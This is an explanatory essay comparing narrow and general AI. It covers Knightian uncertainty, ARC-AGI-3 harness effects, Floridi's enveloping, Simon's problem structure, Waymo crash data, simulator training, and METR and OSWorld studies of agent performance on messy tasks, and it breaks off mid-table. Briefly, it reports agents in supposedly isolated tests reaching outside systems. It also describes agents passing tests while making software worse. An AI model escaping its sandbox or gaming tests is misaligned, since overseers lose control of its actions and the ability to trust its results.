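Suppose two robots each deliver 100 parcels a day until the corridors become one-way. The first robot then delivers 40 parcels on the first day and 10 more each day until it reaches 90, while the second delivers 70 every day. After a week the second robot has delivered more in total, 490 parcels against 480, but after eight days the first is ahead, 570 to 560. The second robot is therefore the better choice if the building changes every week, even though it doesn't learn.

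Temperature errors in AIFS, ECMWF's learned weather model, rose when ECMWF changed the estimates that the model starts from, and further training removed most of the problem. However, it was ECMWF's staff who knew about the change in advance, worked out its effect and retrained the model, as the definition of narrow AI would lead one to expect.

### Unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025) that AI's difficulty with changing rules lies partly in the mathematics of machine learning. They claim that the field largely overlooks robustness to a qualitatively unknown future, and that its standard formalisms exclude Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be expressed as probabilities. Their main example is reinforcement learning.

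The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over every possible next state.

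Suppose the delivery robot can take a lift or the stairs. The lift takes 2 minutes on 90% of trips and 12 minutes when there is a queue, so it averages 3 minutes. The stairs take 4. The robot chooses the lift, which is correct as long as these are the only possible outcomes. But someone might reprogram the lift to stop only at even floors, and the robot's calculation leaves that outcome out entirely rather than giving it too low a probability.

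Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that planning and optimisation are powerful for "known unknowns", where the states and the objective are well defined. For unknown unknowns they look to evolution, which keeps producing different solutions whether or not these improve on the old ones. Within one lifetime, the immune system similarly makes a huge variety of partly random antibodies, so it can respond to substances that neither the individual nor any of its ancestors ever met.

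Lehman and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with evolution, which has no explicit theory of the future but often produces organisms that thrive in unfamiliar places, such as invasive species. People who learned to drive in the United States can drive in Britain at the first attempt. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues thought it too ambitious to expect the same of a self-driving car trained only on American roads.

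Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to AI systems. People notice the invasive species that thrive but rarely hear about introduced animals that died out. An American driver usually knows before leaving the airport that the British drive on the left, so the driver expects the change.

There is also the technical objection that the mathematics can represent many surprises that nobody listed individually. A designer can make the set of states broad enough to include everything observable. If the states are all the pictures that a camera can produce, they already include a picture of a flooded corridor. The designer can also treat an unknown rule as a hidden part of the state, which the machine has to infer from what it sees. Legg and Hutter's formula goes further and covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those whose rules change halfway through.

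A program may still be unprepared for a situation that the formalism can represent. No practical program can consider every computable environment, and a real one learns from the situations its makers happened to supply. The objection refutes the claim that the formalism must exclude such changes, but not the practical claim that systems trained on a limited set of situations will fail outside it.

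### Whether broad training is enough

The strongest reply to that practical claim is that the set needn't be limited in any way that matters. A robot trained in one building learns its corridors, but one trained in 100,000 different buildings, some with one-way corridors or broken lifts, can't memorise them all and may do better to learn how to explore. A new building is then another case of a familiar problem, even if nobody anticipated its oddities. The immune system also handles unforeseen cases by producing variety beforehand.

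Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, doubt that learning programs acquire such reusable skills. They fitted two standard programs to points that followed a regular pattern with a gap in it. The average squared error was about 0.01 outside the gap. Inside the gap, it was 0.29 for a small neural network and 0.42 for the other program. A person could arguably continue the pattern without effort. A supporter of broad training could answer that the programs were trained on only one pattern, and that one trained on thousands might have learned to fill gaps.

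Samothrakis and colleagues also suggest a way to test the disagreement. They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one whose rules, rewards, permitted actions and observations can change abruptly at any point. For example, rooks might start moving like bishops in the middle of a chess game. An AI system would train on standard chess and then face "near" changes, such as shuffled starting positions or new pieces, which varied training could plausibly cover. After training on these variants, it would face "far" changes, such as poker or backgammon. It would get only five to ten demonstration games and no simulator of the new rules, so it couldn't search ahead as AlphaZero does.

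Measuring how results on far changes vary with the breadth of training would decide the matter. If those results keep improving as researchers add more kinds of game, broader training has the effect its supporters claim. If results improve on near changes but level off on far ones, Lehman and colleagues are right that something is missing. The comparison would have to hold the amount of training constant to separate the effect of variety from that of more practice.

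Poker, however, would be a poor far test for a chatbot, because a chatbot's training text contains thousands of pages about poker. Xu and Ren call a related problem "the trap of developer's experience". Once developers have seen a problem, they can build a solution into the machine, and success is no longer evidence that the machine can handle the unknown. A good test therefore needs games that were invented for it and kept secret.

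### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general intelligence, released such a set of games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games need no language or outside knowledge, only basic notions that all people share. People can solve every game, though not everyone necessarily solved them all. The best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes what an AI system sees in a game: one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares, its progress through the levels, and the available actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a square or undoing a move. Nobody tells it what the shapes represent, what the actions do or how to complete a level, so it has to find out by trying things.

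A system gets credit only for levels it completes, with more credit for later levels and less if it takes more actions than people did. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that the system completed 1% of the levels. The scoring measures efficiency by actions in the game and leaves out computing time and money.

In SAIL-ON's terms, ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests characterising and accommodating novelty. It hardly tests detection, because the rules are plainly unfamiliar from the start. By contrast, someone whose familiar software has changed without notice must first realise that their old habits no longer work.

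### Two scores for one model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. By August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gave two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The harness sends a language model one situation at a time, and the model reasons and returns an action before the harness sends the next. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning and compress long conversations to fit within the model's input limit.

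With the Standard harness, the model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. If it worked out that blue squares open doors but didn't write this down, it has to discover it again, and each wasted action lowers the score. The amount of reasoning Astra did before each action affected the two scores differently.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
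|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| **High** | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning effort greatly improved Astra's scores with the Standard harness but made no clear difference with the other harness. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance. The scores suggest that Astra could work out the rules at any of these effort settings, and that with the Standard harness it mainly struggled to retain what it had learned. More reasoning also cost less overall because Astra needed fewer actions.

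OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once the harness kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level.

The Standard harness treats all models alike, so its score is better for comparing them. The other score is closer to what OpenAI's customers can get from the model, and arguably fairer as a comparison with people, who remember their earlier moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' objection that rival developers have no access to the harness used for that score. This is a good reason not to rank Astra above other models because of its 99.9%, but the only information about a game in the preserved reasoning is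 what the model has found out for itself.

Other harnesses can handle more of the task for the model. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* points out that ARC-AGI-3 leaves designers free to present a game as raw images, lists of objects, or descriptions of what changed after each move. A list of objects shows which squares belong together, which a player is supposed to work out. Nvidia's researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with their own harness, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is now the real hero* (2026), an automatic summary of a TechCrunch story. If they used the public games, they could have studied those games while building the harness, which is the problem that Xu and Ren describe.

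The foundation's own competition also rewards purpose-built systems. The winner of its first milestone prize is a narrow system that contains a fairly general model. It combines a small language model with software that turns the game into program variables, so the model can explore the game by writing and running code (ARC Prize, 2026).

### Novelty and the width of a system

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and, according to Live Science, about half as many on average. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan and keep track of the situation.

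AlphaZero's chess network can't play any of these games because it accepts only chess positions and outputs only chess moves. Engineers could train a new network for each game, but the usual method needs a simulator with the rules built in, and the test is whether a system can find the rules. Narrow systems play chess better than general ones, and a narrow system can forecast the weather, which involves enormous numbers of interacting parts. Novelty therefore separates narrow AI from general AI more sharply than the size of a problem or the interaction among its parts.

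It is partly true by definition that narrow systems fail when the rules change, because people have to rebuild or retrain them for a new task. A wide range of abilities was evidently not enough to cope with unfamiliar rules either. In March 2026, the leading models could already translate, write programs and discuss medicine, but they scored below 1% on games that people could solve. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that treats all models alike, so the March result was not a lasting limit.

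The result is good evidence that broad training can prepare a model for particular rules it was never shown, but weaker evidence about situations very different from its training. All the games use the same kind of grid, and developers can practise on the public ones and invent others like them. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many such games, in which case the secret ones differed from them only in detail. Some of the secret games may also have leaked, since testing a commercial model means sending them to its maker's computers. ARC Prize requires the companies to delete them, but acknowledges that limited leakage is possible.

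These worlds are also small, and people have decided in advance what counts as success. According to Live Science, ARC Prize cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. An ARC-AGI-3 game shows which actions are available and when a level is complete. A shopkeeper whose supplier has quietly changed its terms gets no such help and may not notice the change for months.

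## Simplifying the surroundings so that a machine can work in them

People can prepare parts of the physical world for machines, much as ARC-AGI-3's designers prepared its games. A company may clear a warehouse floor, mark it with lines and keep visitors out so that simple robots can work there. The robots then succeed partly because people have made the warehouse a controlled place.

### Enveloping

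The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of preparation enveloping. In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space in which it can work successfully. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) uses the dishwasher as an example. A person at a sink picks up each plate, looks for dirt and scrubs where necessary. A dishwasher doesn't need to recognise a plate or find the dirt, because it sprays everything inside a waterproof box that keeps the water from flooding the kitchen.

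Engineers can often choose between copying the human method and changing the surroundings. In 2012, a team at Carlos III University of Madrid built a humanoid robot called TEO, which later learned to iron shirts, provided that someone put them on the ironing board. Floridi expects homes to use box-shaped machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return ironed ones, rather than robots like TEO. Nike likewise changed the shoe instead of building a robot to tie people's laces. In 2016 it launched a shoe with a sensor, a motor and cables that tighten it around the foot.

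People often have to adapt to the envelope too. Dishwasher owners buy dishwasher-safe plates and wash large pans by hand. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's 2023 book on the ethics of AI, mentions Alessandro Blasimme's related worry about how far enveloping treats people as means rather than ends.

### Difficult tasks and complex tasks

Floridi explains why enveloping succeeds by distinguishing difficulty from complexity. A task is difficult if it takes a lot of skill, and complex if it takes many steps or a lot of memory. (This is a different sense of "complex" from having many interacting parts.) His examples fall into four groups.

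| | Few steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Little skill** | Turning on a light | Washing dishes, chess |
| **Much skill** | Tying shoelaces, football | Ironing shirts |

Machines handle large numbers of steps well but are poor at tasks that require skill. Enveloping helps because it reduces the skill needed, even if it greatly increases the number of steps. In a warehouse designed for robots, for example, software may have to coordinate thousands of movements, but no robot has to climb over a pile of boxes.

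The distinction is clearer for physical skills than for mental ones. Floridi rates chess as easy because people can learn the rules in a few minutes. But people can also learn the basic rules of football quickly, and playing either game well takes years. Chess now looks easy for machines because computation can replace the human skill. If a task counts as "easy" whenever computation can replace the skill it takes, the claim that machines succeed at easy tasks is true by definition.

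Floridi more usefully distinguishes two kinds of rule. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning they create the game and determine every possible move. Massimo Durante points out in the Syndicate discussion that a cork can replace a lost knight, because only the rules for moving it matter. The rules of football are only constraining. They limit kicking a ball, which was already possible without them, and don't determine how the ball bounces or how fast a player can run.

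When a task has constitutive rules, as chess does, a program can generate its own training data. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, about seven times the number of games in a 2018 collection drawn from the whole history of chess. No known rules generate realistic brain tumours, so a program has to learn about them at least partly from real patients. Floridi adds that such a program can still outperform experts. Learned weather models also depend on records of the real world, in their case the atmosphere, and still beat physics-based models on many measures.

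### How problems get their structure

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had already questioned whether controlled problems are a separate type. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six features that people had proposed as marks of a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
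- The solver can represent every move, including illegal ones that it might consider.
- The solver can represent any knowledge that it might acquire about the problem.
- If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the solver's model of the effects is completely accurate.
- All this takes only a practical amount of computing and searching.

Even chess doesn't fully meet this standard, because programs can only estimate which move is best, and an unexpected reply from the opponent creates a new problem. Simon therefore calls chess well structured for a single move but ill structured over a whole game. Proving theorems in formal logic seems closer to the standard because a mechanical checker can test any proof, but the solver may need an idea from outside the original formal language, such as an analogy with another proof.

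Designing a house is at the other extreme. It has no definite test of success, and the list of possible materials is practically endless (Simon's includes ice and camel hides). But an architect works on one part of the problem at a time. While working on the heating, for instance, the architect only needs a system that keeps the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. The architect draws further requirements from memory and reference books as the work goes on.

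Organisations divide up problems in a similar way. Simon quotes an official's account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval leadership set out the general features, such as speed and armour, and about fourteen departments then helped settle the details. Each had a fairly well-structured job, but their requirements often conflicted, so they had to meet to work out compromises. Dividing up a problem can also hide mistakes, because a later decision may undo an earlier one without anyone noticing if the earlier requirement has been forgotten.

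Simon concludes that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Most problems are ill structured when people first encounter them and become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver. One objection is that the preparation must then be the real problem-solving. Simon and Allen Newell had replied that, if so, someone given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem. But Simon accepts that much of the effort goes into preparation.

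It is hard to divide narrow from general AI by the type of problem they solve, because problems of the same type can be more or less well structured. Designing a house is ill structured if the client wants something original, but much less so if the architect uses a standard plan. A narrow program might handle the standard plan and fail at the original design. There is still a difference between narrow and general AI, even if the boundary is blurred. But people can move a problem from one side to the other, so we should ask how much preparation a machine needs and who does it.

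A more general machine could do more of the preparation itself. Simon mentions a program he and John Hayes had written to translate simple written puzzles into a form that another program could solve. A chatbot that turns a vague request into a list of requirements does a much broader version of this. Simon also expected AI to handle ill-structured problems without fundamentally new mechanisms. This prediction has held up less well, since chatbots rely on trained neural networks rather than the hand-written programs he discussed.

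### Driverless cars within stated limits

Engineers can also control a system by choosing which part of it a machine will enter. A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Cars with level 4 automation can do all the driving without human supervision within such limits. A level 5 car could drive in all conditions, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that no such cars exist yet. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body of American car insurers.)

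Floridi predicted in 2019 that driverless cars would become commonplace once people could "envelop" the cars' surroundings, meaning adapt them to what the machine can handle. He thought a driverless airport shuttle was plausible, but not a driverless school bus in his village, where the driver has to cope with snow and with roads that have no satellite coverage.

The limits have since widened far beyond airports. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in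 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this expansion took place within a single week in October.

An independent IIHS study and a comparison based on Waymo's own figures both suggest that these cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas. The IIHS crash rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
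|---|---|---|
| **Driverless distance** | 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026 | About 50 million miles, 2021–2024 |
| **Crashes counted** | Those that injured someone | Those that people would typically report to the police |
| **Waymo's crashes per million miles** | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| **Human drivers' crashes per million miles** | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| **Difference** | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference would still be about 74%. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's result. But its results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

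The comparisons have other weaknesses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless taxis often travel empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. The human drivers include drunk and tired people and people in old cars, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars would be safer than a careful driver in a new car. According to Infobae, the safety researcher Phil Koopman also objects that overall figures can give too little weight to unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents.

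Waymo's safety comparison excludes motorways. None of the five areas it covers gets much snow, although the service has since opened in Denver, which does. The comparison is therefore good evidence about driving on city streets in mild weather, but much weaker evidence about driving in Floridi's village.

But the streets inside these limits are not controlled the way a dishwasher's box is. They still have cyclists, and nobody has fixed in advance what pedestrians may do. Almost half of the remaining injury crashes in Waymo's figures were rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Human drivers, whom Waymo can't control, therefore probably caused many of these injury crashes.

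Waymo's system is narrow, since it only drives, yet it works on public streets, which are open systems in many respects. This is evidence against the claim that only general AI can work in open systems. People still decide where it may operate, though, and sometimes reduce that area. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

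RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports that the company also plans to start services in London and Munich. Waymo can train its cars to drive on the left before they start in London, so this won't be the unprepared first attempt that Lehman and colleagues had in mind.

### From simulated kitchens to real ones

A robot that works in people's homes can't easily avoid unfamiliar surroundings, because every home is different. Many engineers therefore train the robot's control program in a simulator, a program that calculates how objects move. They supply a model of the robot, a set of objects with particular shapes, weights and surfaces, and a rule for scoring each attempt. They can then run far more attempts than they could in a real kitchen, without breaking anything.

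Training a robot in a simulator resembles AlphaZero's training, but the rules of chess fully define the game, while a simulator only approximates a kitchen. Simon similarly said that SHRDLU, the blocks-world program, wasn't a robot in his sense because it had complete and accurate information about its blocks. A real robot has to keep correcting its model when the world turns out to differ from it.

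A small error in the simulator can be enough to make a robot fail. Suppose a robot holds a mug weighing 4 newtons (about 400 grams) between two fingers. Each finger can support a weight of at most μF, where F is the force with which it squeezes and μ measures the friction between finger and mug. The robot can hold the mug if

2μF ≥ 4

which means that F must be at least 2/μ. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, 4 newtons are enough, and the robot may learn to squeeze with 5. But if the real mug is wet and μ is only 0.2, the robot needs 10 newtons and will drop it.

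Engineers can reduce this problem by varying the simulator's settings between attempts, a method called domain randomisation. If μ varies between 0.1 and 0.8, a robot that can't tell how slippery the mug is has to squeeze with 20 newtons every time, which might crush a paper cup. A robot with sensors in its fingers could instead learn to tighten its grip when the mug starts to slip, which would work on many surfaces it had never encountered.

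The variety in a simulator still depends on what the engineers thought to vary. They may include ten thousand kitchens with different lighting and furniture but leave out a toddler who grabs the other side of the mug. The simulator also provides the exact position of every object and a definite rule for when the kitchen is tidy. In a real home, a robot has to estimate positions from its cameras, and the residents may disagree about what counts as tidy.

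People can make up for some of these gaps by changing the home. For example, owners of robot vacuum cleaners often pick up cables and socks before starting the machine. The robot then needs less skill, but the owner has to do part of the cleaning.

### Tests and proof checkers

In programming and mathematics, people have to decide whether an answer is good, but they can automate part of this decision. A unit test runs a piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A proof checker reads a proof in a formal language and verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Both provide the definite test in Simon's list, and they allow a model to learn from millions of attempts without a person marking each one.

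Unit tests cover only the inputs someone has chosen. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, so a million tests would cover a negligible share of them. A program could pass every test by storing the million correct answers and still fail on other inputs.

A formal proof can cover every case, even when there are infinitely many, so a proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If a mathematician formalizes it but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, the statement becomes trivial, because any such number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. The checker will then correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. It also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting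 or whether its proof helps anyone understand the subject.

These tools control part of the work by fixing what counts as success. They don't make answers easy to find, and some short mathematical statements have remained unproven for centuries. Someone also has to translate the original question into a test or a formal statement, and the score won't reflect anything the translation leaves out.

### Turning "improve this software" into tests

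Suppose the manager of a small theatre asks an AI agent to improve the theatre's ticket-booking program. Customers have complained that it is slow and sometimes sells the same seat twice. The request has no definite test of success, so a programmer writes some tests.

| What the manager wants | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| **No seat sold twice** | Two customers request the same seat at once, and exactly one gets it | A seat that staff have promised by phone but not yet entered |
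| **A faster program** | The list of free seats appears within half a second | Delays when hundreds of people try to pay |
| **No loss of existing features** | All 40 of the program's old tests still pass | Features that staff use but nobody wrote a test for |
| **A clearer booking page** | A booking takes no more than five clicks | Whether customers understand what they are clicking |

The agent now has a controlled task. It receives the program and the tests, may change the code, and succeeds if every test passes. It can try one change after another without asking the manager about each.

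But the agent could pass every test and still make the program worse. To prevent double sales, it might allow only one customer at a time to choose a seat and pay. Exactly one of two customers requesting the same seat would then get it, and the list of free seats would still appear quickly. But if each purchase takes two minutes, 300 people would need ten hours to buy tickets for a popular show, which might be a bigger nuisance than the old program's double sales.

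The programmer can add a test in which 300 customers buy tickets at once. Simon's architect also adds requirements when something brings them to mind. The tests improve as people discover what they left out, but they can't include a requirement that nobody has thought of. They also can't easily show whether the theatre should keep its own program or buy one. A high score is therefore good evidence that the agent can meet stated requirements, but weaker evidence that it can do work without clear scoring.

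The programmer would probably also control the agent's surroundings by giving it a copy of the program with invented customers and no connection to the real box office. However, in 2026 several laboratories disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached outside systems, so people need to check any claim that a test is controlled.

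## Whether skill on controlled tasks carries over to open-ended work

An agent can pass every test a programmer writes for a theatre's booking program and still leave the theatre worse off. Test scores are more useful if they also predict how well an agent will do work that nobody has prepared for it, and people have long disagreed about whether they do.

Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of early AI, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the belief that any success on a restricted task is a first step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the argument in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which lists the idea of a continuum from narrow to general intelligence as one of four common fallacies. She thinks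 the obstacle people overlook is usually common sense.

Researchers who believe in such a continuum can reply that language models went from finishing sentences to writing programs without a fundamental change of method.

The dispute is partly about whether the training method or the skill itself should carry over. AlphaZero's training method carried over from chess to Go, but its skill at chess did not. Work on a controlled task may therefore help people design AI systems for open-ended work, even if the skill a system learns on that task doesn't transfer. Whether skill carries over is easier to test with general models, because the same model can attempt both kinds of task.

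Both sides can accept that models do worse on open-ended work, but they should expect different trends. If Dreyfus and Mitchell are right, scores on controlled tasks could keep rising while results on open-ended work stall. If the two kinds of task lie on a continuum, results on both should improve, though open-ended work may lag.

### Measuring tasks by the time people need

Comparing tidy and untidy work requires a scale that applies to both. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long they take skilled people. The study, done at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, used 170 tasks, mainly from programming, cybersecurity and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds, and the longest took many hours. Experienced people spent 2,529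 hours on timed attempts at the tasks.

The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time people need for it, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task that it completes half the time, because the exponent is zero and p is 50% when t equals h.

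The tasks that models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete 50% of the time. If they are five times shorter, a model with a one-hour time horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's o3 had the longest in the study, about 110 minutes, and later models have far exceeded it. But nearly all of the study's tasks had a clear goal and automatic scoring, so the trend alone is weak evidence about open-ended work.

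### Sixteen kinds of mess

To find out how much the tidiness of their tasks mattered, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features they thought would make real work harder for an agent. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each task had, leaving out the very short tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has, from 0 to 16. The table lists all 16, grouped only for convenience.

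| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| **Unclear success** | Scoring is not fully automatic; some of the scoring rules are unstated; a useful answer has to meet requirements that the instructions don't mention; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| **Costly mistakes** | A necessary resource can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting point; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
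| **Changing or hostile surroundings** | Things change even if the agent does nothing; rivals exploit weak play; several processes need coordinating in real time; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| **Missing knowledge** | The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand; an unusual constraint rules out the routine method |
| **Changes to the agent** | The agent has to alter part of itself or build a tool; it has to improve its own general ability |
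| **Origin** | The task comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has simplified it |

The tasks had a mean score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. Success rates on messier tasks fell further below the prediction. The slope of the fitted line was −0.081, so each additional feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Suppose two tasks each take people an hour, but one has a score of 3 and the other a score of 6. If agents complete the first 50% of the time, they should complete the second about 26% of the time.

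The R² of this line was 0.251, so the messiness score accounted for about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length. The other three quarters came from chance and from things the score doesn't measure. The score therefore predicts the average difference between large groups of tidy and untidy tasks much better than it predicts the result of any one task.

The features may also look more harmful than they generally are. Kwa and colleagues chose them partly because models of the time seemed to struggle with them, so the list is somewhat biased against those models. They warn that the adjustment may work less well for models released much earlier or later.

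### Improvement over time

Kwa and colleagues also divided the tasks into a tidier and a messier group and tracked success rates in each from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. The researchers found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slower or had stopped.

If agents have a lower success rate on some tasks but improve at the same rate, they are delayed on those tasks. Forty points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month, so an additional feature that lowers success rates by 8 points sets agents back by nearly six months, and three such features by about a year and a half. The conversion is rough because success rates can't rise in a straight line forever, but a delay fits the idea of a continuum better than the idea of a first step that leads nowhere.

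Even when models improve on tidy and messy tasks together, that does not prove that skill carried over from the tidy ones. AI companies train their models on many kinds of work at once, and may have trained them directly on messy tasks. Models would then improve on both kinds of task even if practice on one did nothing for the other. A better test would train one copy of a model only on tidy tasks and another on the same amount of mixed work, then compare them on a kind of messy task that neither had seen.

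The comparison also leaves out the upper half of the scale. The "messier" group was messy only relative to a collection with a mean score of 3.2, so the equal improvement may not extend to tasks scoring 9 to 16. The straight line can't extend that far either. A task scoring 12 is 8.8 points above the mean, which would reduce its success rate by 71 percentage points. If its length alone predicted 60%, the line would give a rate below zero.

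The line must therefore flatten somewhere, but nobody can tell from these tasks whether success would settle at a low level or fall to almost zero. Some features may also do more harm together than separately. An agent that notices an irreversible mistake can at least stop, and one that can't check its answer can try again if mistakes are reversible. But an agent that can't check its answer when mistakes are irreversible may do lasting damage without finding out.

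### Untidy for whom?

Two smaller experiments by Kwa and colleagues make it harder to treat untidiness as a single quantity. In one, an agent had to find a fact in a collection of research papers. In a messier version of the task, the files and folders had meaningless names and the agent was no longer told which paper to look in. People needed 53 minutes for this version instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%.

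The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", although the file's name contained "ARA". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out the misleading name, it searched more widely. This is one task and one old model, but it shows that making a task messier for people does not necessarily make it harder for a model, and that a hint meant to help can make the model do worse.

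The other experiment used real requests for changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the programs. One request was to add simple comments to ten files, and the staff could do this in under five minutes. A contractor took 93 minutes and did not get full marks, and AI agents failed in all 30 attempts.

The agents did much worse than their time horizons predicted when measured against the staff's times, but about as well as predicted when measured against the contractors' times. So real work is hard for agents partly because they lack local knowledge, as a capable human newcomer does. Unlike the contractors, who often didn't know the tools, the agents knew the tools but had trouble with how the whole project fitted together.

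### Office work on a real desktop

Software may be an unusually favourable field for AI, since programs are text and computers can test them. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested general models on a broader range of computer work. Its 108 tasks include filing expenses, editing videos and applying for a visa. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

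In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, compares them with bank records and looks up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. If the documents conflict or something is missing, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another language model with only a limited set of facts.

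This system is more open than those in most benchmarks, although people still wrote the surprises and the scoring beforehand. A program runs an average of about 27 checks on the final result of each task. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the benchmark, a task counts as fully complete only if every check succeeds. The partial score is the average share of checks that succeed.

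The best model at the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld. Its generality did not make it reliable at long office work, and anyone judging it by its score on the short tasks would have badly overestimated it.

Full completion is a strict standard, since a single wrong date in an otherwise perfect claim counts as a failure. But the agents finished some tasks entirely and went badly wrong on others, so the failures were not only small slips spread evenly over the tasks. If each of 27 checks had an independent 54.8% chance of success, an agent would complete only about one task in ten million.

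### Four tasks out of nine

XLANG Lab also compared which tasks are difficult for people and which are difficult for agents. It classed a task as easy for people if a skilled person needed less than 30 minutes and hard if they needed more than two hours. It classed a task as easy for agents if the average partial score of five models was above 70% and hard if it was below 30%.

| Difficulty for people | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
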